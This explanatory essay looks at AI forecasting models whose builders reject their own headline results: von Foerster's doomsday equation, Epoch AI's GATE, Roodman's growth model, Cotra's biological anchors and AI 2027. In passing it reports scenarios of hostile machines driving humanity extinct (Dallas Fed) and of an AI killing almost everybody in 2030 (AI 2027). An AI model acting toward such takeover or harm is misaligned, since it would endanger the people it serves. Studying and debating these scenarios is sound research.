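# When AI modelers do not believe their own models' results

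## What it means to disbelieve a model you built

A quantitative model is a set of equations that turns assumptions into numbers. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) use such models to estimate how fast AI could make the economy grow, when AI will be able to do a given kind of work, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The people who build these models do not always believe the results. A team may publish a date, a growth rate or a probability and explain in the same report that it expects something else. Readers then have to decide whether to rely on the model's result, the modelers' own estimate, or some mixture of the two.

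The habit of disbelieving one's own model is older than AI. One of the clearest cases is a 1960 paper on world population, whose title contains a date that has just passed.

### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an article in the journal *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They began with a standard equation. If N is the number of people and a is their "productivity", meaning births minus deaths per person per year, then

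dN/dt = a N

If a is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that a falls as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food and make easier prey, and under that assumption the population levels off. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that humans are different. People communicate, so they can pool their efforts until the whole species acts like one player in a game against nature. More people then means better technology and better living conditions, and a should go up with N. They wrote this as

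a = a₀ N^(1/k)

where a₀ and k are constants. Putting the second equation into the first and integrating gives

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the year and K is another constant. An exponential curve never reaches infinity at any finite date. This one does, at t₀, because each doubling takes less time than the one before. When k is close to 1 the population doubles roughly every time the remaining years halve. In 1960, with 67 years left, that meant a doubling in about 34 years. By 2016 it would have meant five and a half.

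The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and found the values that fitted best:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The curve typically differed from the data by about 7% over two thousand years. The fitted date, t₀ = 2026.87, falls in mid-November, but von Foerster and his coauthors gave it a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the fit alone does not explain why they chose a particular Friday. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, who said "It was a joke" and that November 13 was von Foerster's birthday.

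The table compares the formula with rounded estimates of the real population. The last column shows the yearly growth rate the formula requires at each date.

| Year | Formula | Real population | Growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.7% |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion | 53% |

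For about three decades the curve predicted population well, and its errors were underestimates. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 piece "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. Population then fell behind the formula. The world now has about 8.3 billion people, according to DeGeurin (2026) in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*.

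*Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) points out that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper came out, but the formula's totals stayed right until the 1990s. For some thirty years, anyone who checked only the totals would have gained confidence in the model, even though its central assumption, that growth speeds up as the population rises, had stopped being true.

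### Did the authors believe it?

Von Foerster probably did not believe his doomsday prediction, though he never quite said so in print. His paper's subtitle says population will approach infinity only if it "grows as it has grown" over the past two millennia. The paper also contains several jokes. He and his coauthors remark that Charlemagne, given their equation and the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They run the curve backwards to find "Adam", the date when the population was one, and place him about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed by any estimate they knew of. They argue that technology will keep feeding everybody, so our great-great-grandchildren will not starve but "will be squeezed to death".

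The paper ends by arguing for population control. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would keep the world's population steady as a thermostat does temperature, and calculates that in 1960 this would have meant roughly halving the birth rate, to slightly more than two children per family. Nobody proposes a way to avoid an event they regard as certain, so on this reading the infinite population is meant to show that the trend has to stop somehow, and the practical question is whether people stop it on purpose.

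People who asked von Foerster about his equation, or wrote about it at the time, mostly agree that he did not mean its prediction literally. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that he "does not really believe" in the infinite population it predicts and was using it to draw attention to population growth. Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that it was a tongue-in-cheek warning to act before the planet's limits stopped that growth. Von Foerster worked in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, and on Rocha's account he also meant the absurd result to show that extrapolation from past data fails for any system that can adapt.

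The historian Alan MacEachern is less sure. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), which draws on von Foerster's archive, he notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician, defended the article with spirit against critical letters and "never broke character". When *Science* forwarded him one letter, von Foerster took it for an attack and wrote a withering reply, which he had to revise in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke. He and his coauthors also wrote, in a sentence that reads like an ordinary forecast, that they could now predict doomsday to within about ten years. But whether the article was a warning, a satire or a trick, von Foerster did not expect infinitely many people.

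Much of the press dropped the condition anyway. The headline of Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) has no "if" in it. Even Keay, a physicist, described the result as a forecast to New Zealand readers in *Future Of The Human Race "Standing Room Only," Scientists Predict*. In April 1962 the three authors published another paper in *Science*, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", whose title makes the distinction that the headlines had left out.

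### Terms

A demographer who ran the formula in 1960 for the year 2000 might have got 6.9 billion but expected 6 billion, because she thought birth rates would fall. The 6.9 billion is the *model output*, the number or distribution that a model produces with its chosen settings, before anyone adjusts it. The 6 billion is her *overall forecast*, what she expects to happen given the model and everything else she knows. Modelers often call this their "all-things-considered" view. The difference, minus 0.9 billion, is her *adjustment*. Von Foerster and his colleagues published a model output but no overall forecast, which is why people still argue about what they thought.

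A *conditional projection* states what follows if the model's assumptions hold, without claiming that they will. "Infinity in 2026 if growth continues as before" is one. Most official population figures have the same status, and *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, by the demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1984), explains why. A statistical agency cannot describe the future before it happens, so it is responsible only for correctly working out what its assumptions imply. The rest is left to the user: "Let the user take responsibility for treating its work as forecasting." Keyfitz saw that this was convenient, since publishing a projection encourages people to read it as a prediction, while the conditional form lets the author later deny having made one.

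*Parameter uncertainty* is doubt about the values in a model's equations, such as the margin of 5.5 years either side of 2026.87. *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about whether the equations themselves are right or complete, for example whether productivity keeps rising with population. The doomsday formula's error was structural, because even with t₀ moved to the late end of its margin, 2032, and the other values unchanged, the formula gives about 33 billion people for November 2026, four times the real figure.

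A *Monte Carlo simulation* runs a model many times with randomly drawn settings to get a distribution of results. Drawing a thousand values of t₀ from within the published margin would give a thousand doomsdays scattered over a decade or so, but every run would end in infinity. This is easy to forget when a model produces a wide spread of outcomes, because the spread usually comes from varying the parameters while the model's structure stays the same.

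### One model, several headline numbers

Some apparent disbelief turns out to be a misunderstanding about which number to quote. Suppose that a technology needs two breakthroughs, one after the other. The first takes 1 year with probability 40%, 4 years with probability 30%, or 10 years with probability 30%. The second takes 1 year with probability 60% or 8 years with probability 40%. Assume the two are independent. The possible totals are:

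| Total | Ways to get there | Probability | Chance of being done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 + 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 5 years | 4 + 1 | 18% | 42% |
| 9 years | 1 + 8 | 16% | 58% |
| 11 years | 10 + 1 | 18% | 76% |
| 12 years | 4 + 8 | 12% | 88% |
| 18 years | 10 + 8 | 12% | 100% |

The model produces three different numbers, all correct. The most likely outcome is 2 years. The median outcome, the point by which the chance of success passes one half, is 9 years. If a modeler sets each input to its own median (4 years for the first breakthrough, 1 year for the second) and runs the model once, the result is 5 years.

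They differ for two reasons. First, a delay can be far longer than usual but cannot be shorter than zero, which pulls the median later than the most likely value. Second, the median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians. Here, a single run at median settings leaves out the 40% of cases where the second breakthrough is slow. So if a team puts "2 years" in its paper's title and one of its members tells a journalist "more like 9", that person may not disagree with the model.

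### Four kinds of disbelief

Where the disbelief is real, it comes in several forms, and they should change a reader's mind in different ways.

**The model was never a forecast.** The modeler stands by the deduction but makes no claim that the premise is true. If the 1960 paper is read as a warning, it is this kind of model and has no error to correct. A reader who wants a forecast has to estimate how likely the premise is to hold. The problem, as Keyfitz noticed, is that an author can enjoy the attention a prediction gets and then point to the "if" when the prediction fails, so it matters how prominent the "if" was originally.

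A modeler may believe the direction of a result but not its size, as with the 23% growth figure from GATE, an economic model of AI. Time's reporter understood von Foerster to mean roughly that a population that keeps growing faster is heading for trouble, whatever the year. Such a result can still help to rank options, but it is a poor basis for a budget. It also matters whether the direction was a finding or an assumption. In von Foerster's doomsday model it was partly a finding, because if past growth had been exponential, the fit would have given a value of 1/k near zero, and it gave a value near one.

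**The mechanism holds only within a range.** Von Foerster and his colleagues warned that their law assumes people communicate, and that this assumption loses its meaning far enough back in time. Extrapolated that far, the law puts Adam 200 billion years ago. It must also fail in the future, because the Earth's surface is finite. A modeler in this position can rarely say where the range ends. The law's good fit over two thousand years did not help locate the limit, and the growth rate began to fall within about a decade of publication.

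**The number is wrong in a known direction.** Someone who models when a technology will arrive, and leaves out the time it takes to build factories, knows that the date will come out too early. The output can then serve as a bound ("no sooner than this"), but only if everything else the model leaves out pushes the date the same way or has a small effect. In 1987 the population formula gave 4.7 billion when the real population was 5.0 billion, so a person comparing the two would have corrected the formula upward. By 2000 the formula was 0.7 billion too high.

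A modeler can hold more than one of these views. Von Foerster seems to have held at least two, treating the date as conditional and the law as limited in range.

Disbelieving a model's result is different from attaching an ordinary caveat to it. Nearly every modeling paper warns that its inputs are rough and its results uncertain, but its author can still regard the published number as the best available guess. A caveat widens the range around that number without moving the center, whereas a modeler who disbelieves the result would move the center or no longer claim that there is one. In the model that predicts an infinite population in 2026, the 5.5-year margin on t₀ is a caveat, while not expecting an infinite population in any year is disbelief. A rough test is whether the modeler would bet on the published number at the odds the model implies. A modeler with caveats might want slightly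 better odds but would have no preference about which side to take, while one who thinks the date is too early would happily take the late side.

Doubts about a model are hard to distinguish from disagreement with its result when they lean mostly in one direction. If the factors a model omits could delay an event by decades but hasten it by only a year or two, taking them seriously pushes the median later, even for someone who has no particular complaint about the model. A long enough list of caveats that all point the same way amounts to an adjustment, even if the author never states its size.

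## Growth models whose builders reject the headline numbers

In March 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model of how AI could change the world economy. On its default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. Growth of 23% would add more than $25 trillion to world output in a single year.

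Three months later, two of GATE's builders, Potlogea and Ho (2025), called that result "extremely unlikely" in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They also wrote that working on the model had made them take very fast growth more seriously. Their reasons for holding both views depend on how the model works.

### How GATE turns investment into growth

*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) describes an integrated assessment model, meaning one that links an economy to another system, in this case AI development, so that each affects the other.

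The loop starts when the simulated world, which has an output of $110 trillion a year in 2025, invests part of that output in AI chips and in research on better chips and algorithms. All of this raises *effective compute*, the computing power available for AI multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the algorithms. On the default settings, buying as many chips in one year as the world already owns costs ten times their normal price, because the chip supply chain expands slowly. Research has diminishing returns, so doubling its budget speeds up progress by only about 10%.

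Compute then automates work. The builders rank every task in the economy by how hard it is for an AI, and assume that AI can already do 10% of them. They estimate that training a system to do every task takes about 10^36.5 effective operations, a figure from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who compared AI training with the human brain and with evolution. The largest training run in their starting year used about 5 × 10^25. AI can do only 10% of tasks until training reaches roughly 10^30.5 operations, and after that each tenfold increase adds about 15% of all tasks. Running a system for longer can make up for some missing training.

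Once AI can do a task, the world can run as many "digital workers" on it as its compute allows. Replacing one person for a year takes at least 10^15 operations on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. The 10^28 operations a year available at the start would be enough to run ten trillion digital workers on the easiest task, or ten thousand on the hardest if AI could do it. These workers raise output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research.

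An imaginary planner makes all the spending decisions for the world. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research, and divides compute between training new systems and running existing ones. The aim is to make people's lifetime utility as large as possible:

∫ e^(−(β−g)t) · (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) dt

Here c is consumption per person, t is time and g is population growth. The discount rate β is 5% a year and makes later consumption count for less. The parameter η is 1.45 and makes extra consumption worth less to people who already consume a lot. Since no formula gives the best plan, a program starts with a guess and improves it in small steps.

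Two features of this planner push investment up. It knows in advance that AI will eventually do every task and how much compute that will take, whereas real investors have to guess. It also counts all the benefits of AI research to everyone, while a real company profits from only some of them.

### The work that AI cannot do yet

If a clinic gets unlimited free paperwork but no more nurses, it can treat only somewhat more patients. Economists call this kind of bottleneck a Baumol effect, and it is the main brake on growth in GATE. One number, the substitution parameter ρ, sets its strength. If x(i) is the amount of work that people and AIs do on task i, the total labor input W and world output Y are

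W = ( ∫ x(i)^ρ di )^(1/ρ)

Y = A · W^0.65 · K^0.35

where K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and A is a constant. When ρ is negative, the scarcest tasks count most. The closer ρ comes to zero, the more easily plenty of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. The default is −0.65, and the builders allow anything from −5 to −0.2.

An extreme case illustrates these values. Suppose that AI supplies unlimited labor for a share f of tasks and none for the rest. If all the workers AI displaces move to the remaining tasks, W is at most (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1) times its level without automation. If none can move, the limit is (1 − f)^(1/ρ) times that level. The table gives the limits.

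| Share of tasks AI can do | ρ = −5, people move | ρ = −0.65, people stay put | ρ = −0.65, people move | ρ = −0.2, people move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 2.3 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 90% | 16 | 35 | 346 | 1 million |

The default run uses the fourth column. Raising the share of tasks AI can do from 30% to 50% more than doubles the limit on labor input, so if automation rises that much in a few years, the economy grows very fast, even though people still do half of the tasks. The limit also depends heavily on ρ. At 50% automation, it is 2.3 at one end of ρ's permitted range and 64 at the other.

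The evidence for GATE's default of ρ = −0.65 is thin. Erdil and his colleagues took it from a statistical review of earlier estimates, which put the elasticity of substitution, σ, for the US economy between 0.45 and 0.87. Converting both ends with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ and averaging gives about −0.69, close to the default. But the review measured how easily capital replaces labor in the economy as a whole, while ρ in GATE describes how easily one task replaces another.

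Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, two economists who discussed the model on their podcast, object to using a single value at all. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, Benzell points out that the formula requires the same elasticity for every pair of tasks, including trimming a hedge and driving a bus. Fradkin adds that automating a task may hardly raise output. For example, software now writes their podcast's transcript, but they would probably have had no transcript without it, so it saved them little labor. He grants that macroeconomists make this sort of assumption all the time.

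### The numbers the builders rejected

In the default run, growth passes 20% a year when AI can do about 30% of tasks. It passes 30% a year, the usual threshold for *explosive growth*, when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. The run also puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with Stargate, a data center project led by OpenAI that had attracted commitments of $500 billion.

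The reasoning behind the $25 trillion starts with the wages of the world's workers, which total about $50 trillion a year. If AI will one day do all of that work, doing so even a year sooner is worth a huge sum, and a planner who is sure of this will give up a lot of consumption now to make that happen.

Epoch AI never presented either number as a forecast. *GATE* (2025), its post announcing the model, cited the sudden jump in AI investment, which the model then put at 20% of world output, as an example of an unrealistic result. Epoch's documentation describes the outputs as conditional forecasts that do not represent what the institute expects, and calls the quantitative results "substantially more uncertain and unreliable" than the qualitative ones. It explains that the first simulated years look so unlike the present because the program searches for the best plan, and nothing ties that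 plan to what investors are doing today.

GATE's 23% growth in 2027 depends on compute that the model's planner begins buying in 2025, when it spends a quarter of the world's output on AI. The real world did not spend that much in 2025, so 23% growth would not follow even if every equation in GATE were right. A reader who wanted a forecast would have to replace the planner's spending with actual spending and run the model again.

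Fradkin and Benzell, both outsiders, were blunter about the size of the error, and each put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at around one in a thousand. Benzell remarked that the easiest way to get it would be to destroy much of the economy in 2026, which would lower the base for measuring 2027 growth.

### Trying to tame the model

The builders looked for forces that would slow the economy down and wrote three of them into optional add-ons.

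One add-on makes the planner undervalue research, as a company does when its rivals share the benefits. In Potlogea and Ho's test, the planner acts as if research spending were a tenth of its real size. A second add-on makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. Automation has a 50% chance of stopping at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance of reaching all of them, and the planner learns which only when AI passes 30%. The last add-on fixes every worker to one task for life, so people whose work AI takes over never move to another. This is harsher than any real labor market, and it corresponds to the "stay put" column in the table above.

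Underrating research barely changed investment in 2025, but adding the uncertainty cut it from 24% of world output to about 15%, or more than $16 trillion. With all three add-ons, world growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak in the 20th century. Growth still became explosive around full automation.

Potlogea and Ho take this as a sign that fast growth is a robust result. It is robust to these three changes, but none of them affects the long-run outcome in the model. Even in the uncertainty add-on, where the planner has doubts, AI eventually does every task. According to Epoch's documentation, the settings that matter most are the compute needed for full automation, the point at which automation starts to rise, and the returns to research on chips and algorithms. The add-ons don't change the first two and mainly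 alter how much the planner spends on that research. Varying all of these settings, along with ρ, would be a better test of how robust the result is.

Potlogea and Ho did not add more brakes on growth because they worried that each one would make it harder to tell whether slower growth was a result of the model or something they had forced on it. For the same reason, they left all three add-ons out of the default run, which produced the number that drew the most attention. They could have lowered that number before publication but chose not to.

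### What they kept, and what the reviewers thought of it

Potlogea and Ho still conclude that AI can speed up growth a great deal well before it can do everything, because the Baumol effect is weaker than skeptics assume. They admit that they expected explosive growth from a model in which the labor force can expand as fast as chips do, but they were surprised by how little automation it took. They also still think the world may be investing too little in AI. They conclude that nobody should be very confident about explosive growth either way, and they consider it overconfident to put the probability that growth exceeds 30% a year at some point this century below 1% or above 99%.

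The conclusion about investment is harder to defend. Potlogea and Ho list many possible reasons why real investors spend so much less than the planner, including fear of regulation or taxes, the cost of robots for physical work, and conformism. They also acknowledge that investors may see flaws in GATE that its builders do not, but they could not tell which reason matters most. If conformism explains the gap, it is evidence about investors, but if investors are right about the flaws, it is evidence only about GATE.

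Epoch AI had invited two reviewers before the release, and they doubted the model from opposite directions. Ben Golub, an economist at Northwestern University, praised it and recommended publication, but his posted review warned that "many of the qualitative predictions might be fragile" if ρ changes over time or differs across the economy. An AI that helps an experienced employee today could supervise or replace the same employee later, and a constant ρ rules that out. The qualitative predictions were the part of the model that its builders wanted to keep. Golub also questioned whether the world spends too little on AI research. Companies ignore some of its benefits to others, but they also ignore its risks, such as losing control of weapons, so slowing down might be good for society.

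Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought GATE was far too cautious. He spent about three hours on the paper, skipping or skimming some sections. In comments that Epoch AI also posted, he wrote that it makes "fatal assumptions". In his view, GATE effectively ignores AIs that work faster or better than any person and could use that advantage to speed up AI research or chip factory construction. Even its most aggressive preset, the 95th percentile scenario, was much tamer than the outcome he considered median.

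Potlogea and Ho took criticism from both sides as one reason to trust the overall message. Such criticism supports a wide range better than it supports GATE's central result, since two large errors in opposite directions need not cancel. GATE's omissions also push in both directions, so the 23% can't serve even as an upper bound. Accounting for robots, scarce training data and the slow spread of new technology would lower growth, while accounting for faster progress in the rest of science would raise it.

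GATE may also fail to solve its own equations correctly. Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes sharply. About a year after GATE's release, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* said the model had more than forty parameters, a "clunky" way of finding solutions, and add-ons that make it especially unstable. Potlogea and Ho do not report how much this instability affects the 23% figure.

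### GATE against the economy of 2026

Although 2027 has not begun, the economy is nowhere near the path in the default run. The United States produces only about a quarter of world output, so even if it grew by 10% in 2027, the rest of the world would have to grow by about 27% for world output to grow by 23%.

Some of the growth that AI does bring also comes from spending on AI rather than from its use. Wells (2026), *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, an article in the Richmond Fed's magazine, reports that St. Louis Fed researchers split AI's contribution to US growth into four categories: information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data center construction. All four count what companies spend on building AI. GATE's 23% comes mostly from what AI produces once it is in use, so a boom in data centers is little evidence for it.

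Investment is also far below what the planner would choose. Epoch's announcement put 10% of world output at about fifty times the early 2025 level, which implies that actual investment was about 0.2%, or a little over $200 billion a year. Spending has risen steeply since then, but even $1 trillion in 2026 would be less than 1% of world output and one twenty-fifth of what the planner would have spent in 2025.

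Newer work has avoided presenting a single default run. In a September working paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) present three scenarios for the years to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and GDP grows by 15% a year. Even this is slower growth than in GATE's default run, and it arrives three years later. With three scenarios, a headline is less likely to feature the wrong one, but readers still have to decide how likely each is.

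### Roodman's explosion in 2047

Erdil and his colleagues left a powerful feedback loop out of GATE. AI could speed up research in general, which would raise the constant A in the production formula, and faster research would in turn pay for more AI. One reason they gave was that, for many settings, growth would accelerate so sharply that consumption would have no upper limit and the planner's problem would become very hard to solve. David Roodman built a model of that kind of growth in 2020 for the grant maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

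Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. They begin at $1.6 billion a year, which is four million people living on $400 each, and end at $73.6 trillion, both in 1990 dollars. Output has tended to grow faster as it has become larger. The simplest way to write that down is

growth rate of Y = s · Y^B

where Y is world output and s and B are positive constants. Like the 1960 population equation, this one reaches infinity at a definite date. The curve that best fits the history gets there in 2047. It passes $500 trillion in 2037 and $30 quadrillion at the start of 2046.

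Roodman hoped that adding chance would soften this result, since a smooth curve leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions. He borrowed mathematics from the theory of stock option prices, in which random shocks hit a quantity at every moment and each shock affects everything that follows. He fitted the model's four parameters to the historical data and then ran 10,000 simulated histories from 10,000 BCE. The histories varied widely. In a smaller set of twenty, one economy exploded before 3000 BCE and others had still not exploded by 5000 CE.

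Almost every simulated economy eventually exploded. In simulations starting from 10,000 BCE, the chance of never exploding was about 1 in 100 million, and the median explosion date was 1527. In simulations starting from actual 2019 output, the chance fell to 1 in 10^69, and the median date was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

Roodman notes that the simulations behind these probabilities account for random events and uncertainty about the parameters, but not for the possibility that the equation has the wrong form. Even a small chance that growth will stop accelerating for a reason the equation omits would far outweigh the 1 in 10^69.

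Roodman also tested the model against history and published its failures. He fitted it to the data up to 1700, simulated the next 120 years many times, and checked where the real 1820 figure fell among the results. He repeated this for other dates. If the model were right, the real figures would be spread evenly across the simulated range, with no pattern from one date to the next. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, so growth during the industrial revolution was faster than earlier history implied. The four figures since 1990 were all low. Growth in recent decades has been slower and steadier than the model predicts, which is the most direct evidence against an explosion in 2047.

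Roodman kept the model because the acceleration has a basis in ordinary economics. In a simple example, an economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the labor, capital and skills doubles output, and better technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. The next generation can invest four times as much, which takes each input from 2 to 6 and output to 6 × 6, or 36. Output therefore grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the next. Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this acceleration because it assumes that the growth of technology doesn't depend on how rich the society is. Roodman thinks this is the less realistic assumption, since richer societies spend more on research.

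He thinks the infinity marks the point where the model becomes inaccurate because something it leaves out starts to matter. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the simulated economy still took off, but it exhausted the resources and output collapsed. He therefore reads the infinity as a sign that the human economy is unstable and might "spike or plunge or follow a complicated path in between". If the long pattern continues, he expects AI to be the most likely cause of the next surge. He gives no date for it and says he does not know whether most technological progress lies ahead or behind.

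Roodman rejects his model's prediction of infinite output but accepts its implication of instability. He has better grounds for this than von Foerster had in 1960, because he measured where his model fails. But instability is a weaker claim than the precise date of 2047 suggests, and that date is the part of the result Roodman trusts least.

### Extreme scenarios on a Dallas Fed chart

Researchers can also publish scenarios they reject without having modeled them. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* on its website. The article, by two of the bank's researchers, Wynne and Derr, charts US output per person from 1870, with several possible paths to 2050. On one path, which they call a benign singularity, machines improve so fast that scarcity ends. On another, hostile machines drive humanity extinct. Wynne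 and Derr label both paths hypothetical and find "little empirical evidence" for giving either much weight.

The path they find more reasonable adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade. US output per person has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1870, and the extra growth would add a few thousand dollars per person by 2050. They took the 0.3 from the bottom of a range by economists at Goldman Sachs, which runs up to 3.0 with a median of 1.5. They don't explain why they chose the lowest figure, so readers can't check that choice. They argue briefly against the two dramatic lines, which readers were unlikely to mistake for forecasts, but the choice of 0.3 over 1.5 matters more to anyone planning a budget.

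## Timeline models published beside a separate personal forecast

Forecasters who estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability have been more open about their adjustments than Wynne and Derr were. Several publish the date their model gives, the date they personally expect, and their reasons for the difference. Much of this work builds on a 2020 report whose author said which of her inputs she had studied least.

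### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when somebody could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She compared the computing power needed for training with the effective compute that the biggest developers would have each year, and looked for the year when they would have enough. GATE later used her compute figure for full automation.

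The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the idea of comparing computers with brains to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 expected human-level AI by 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Cotra later took a weighted average of five guesses about the compute needed, her "biological anchors". Some started from the computing capacity of a human brain, and the most extreme counted all the computation that animals' brains have done over the history of evolution. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 operations, which left a gap of around twelve factors of ten. Her median date was about 2050.

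Cotra had to project how fast algorithms would become more efficient. She relied mainly on a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who had rebuilt image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best program of 2012. That amount fell about 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra judged that progress toward a transformative model would be slower, because researchers could optimize directly for the image test but could not yet run tests on a transformative model, and because such a model might need progress on several separate problems. She projected a gain of about 30% a year, compared with about 70% in the image data.

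Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input, that there was "massive room for judgment", and that some readers would want to adjust the other way. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reprints the passage.

### Karnofsky's bounds

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used Cotra's method even though he agreed with most of the criticism he had heard of it. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he wrote that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error on the hardest tasks, as her calculation assumes. The calculation also leaves out things he was nearly sure would matter, such as the difficulty of finding good training data. He therefore used it to work out which opinions about timelines would be hard to defend, and did not read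 her median as the most likely date.

Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford to train models ten times the size of a human brain on tasks where a single attempt takes a huge amount of computation. By 2100 they could afford to repeat all the computation of evolution. If transformative AI had still not arrived, a shortage of compute could hardly be the reason, and researchers would have had decades to work on everything else.

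| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | about 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

Karnofsky also lowered his forecast for 2060 to 50%, because he thought a claim this large carries a burden of proof. On most topics, being "mildly surprised" if something didn't happen would mean a probability of 60–65% to him.

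Bounds are more robust than a median, but they still depend on how fast compute grows. Faster growth makes the bounds for later dates safer, because very large training runs become affordable sooner, but it weakens the upper bound on the probability for 2036. Karnofsky had little sympathy for anyone who put more than 50% on that year, but Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who later built on Cotra's work, now expect AI that matches top human experts before then.

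### Why 2050 looks too late

In 2025 John Crox checked the inputs to Cotra's model and a later extension of it against data from Epoch AI. He found that effective compute had been growing about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had expected about 3.6-fold. Compute takes about 22 years to grow by twelve factors of ten at 3.6-fold a year, and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold. The full calculation is more complicated, but the effect is similar.

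Computing power actually grew 3.6-fold a year, which matches Cotra's total only by coincidence, and algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, not the 1.3 times Cotra had assumed. That underestimate accounts for a factor of 2.3 in the total error of 3. Much of the rest probably comes from companies running training for longer, which Cotra had left out.

Cotra's adjustment increased the error but did not cause most of it. If she had used the image data unadjusted, she would have expected growth of about 4.7-fold a year, still less than half the real figure. Later research found that the speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had worried that the image data would overstate progress on harder problems, but they understated it.

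Two critics had noticed this weakness in Cotra's model. The blogger Nostalgebraist mentioned almost in passing that its forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argued that the model was overconfident because Cotra used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median forecast.

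In this case the model's structure held up better than its parameters. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, which adds the effect of AI on AI research, gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's measured growth rates. The view that 2050 is too late is widespread but still an opinion, because nobody has built transformative AI yet.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, leads the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about a year. In the ending the writers thought more likely, the AI kills almost everybody in 2030.

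Kokotajlo's median forecast slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing *AI 2027*, and his colleagues' medians were later, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. They kept the story set in 2027 because that was still his most likely year, and also "because it would be annoying to change".

Alongside the story, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) built two models in *Timelines Forecast* to estimate when a leading company would have a *superhuman coder*. They defined this as an AI that can do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and that is efficient enough for 5% of the company's computers to run 30 copies for every human engineer.

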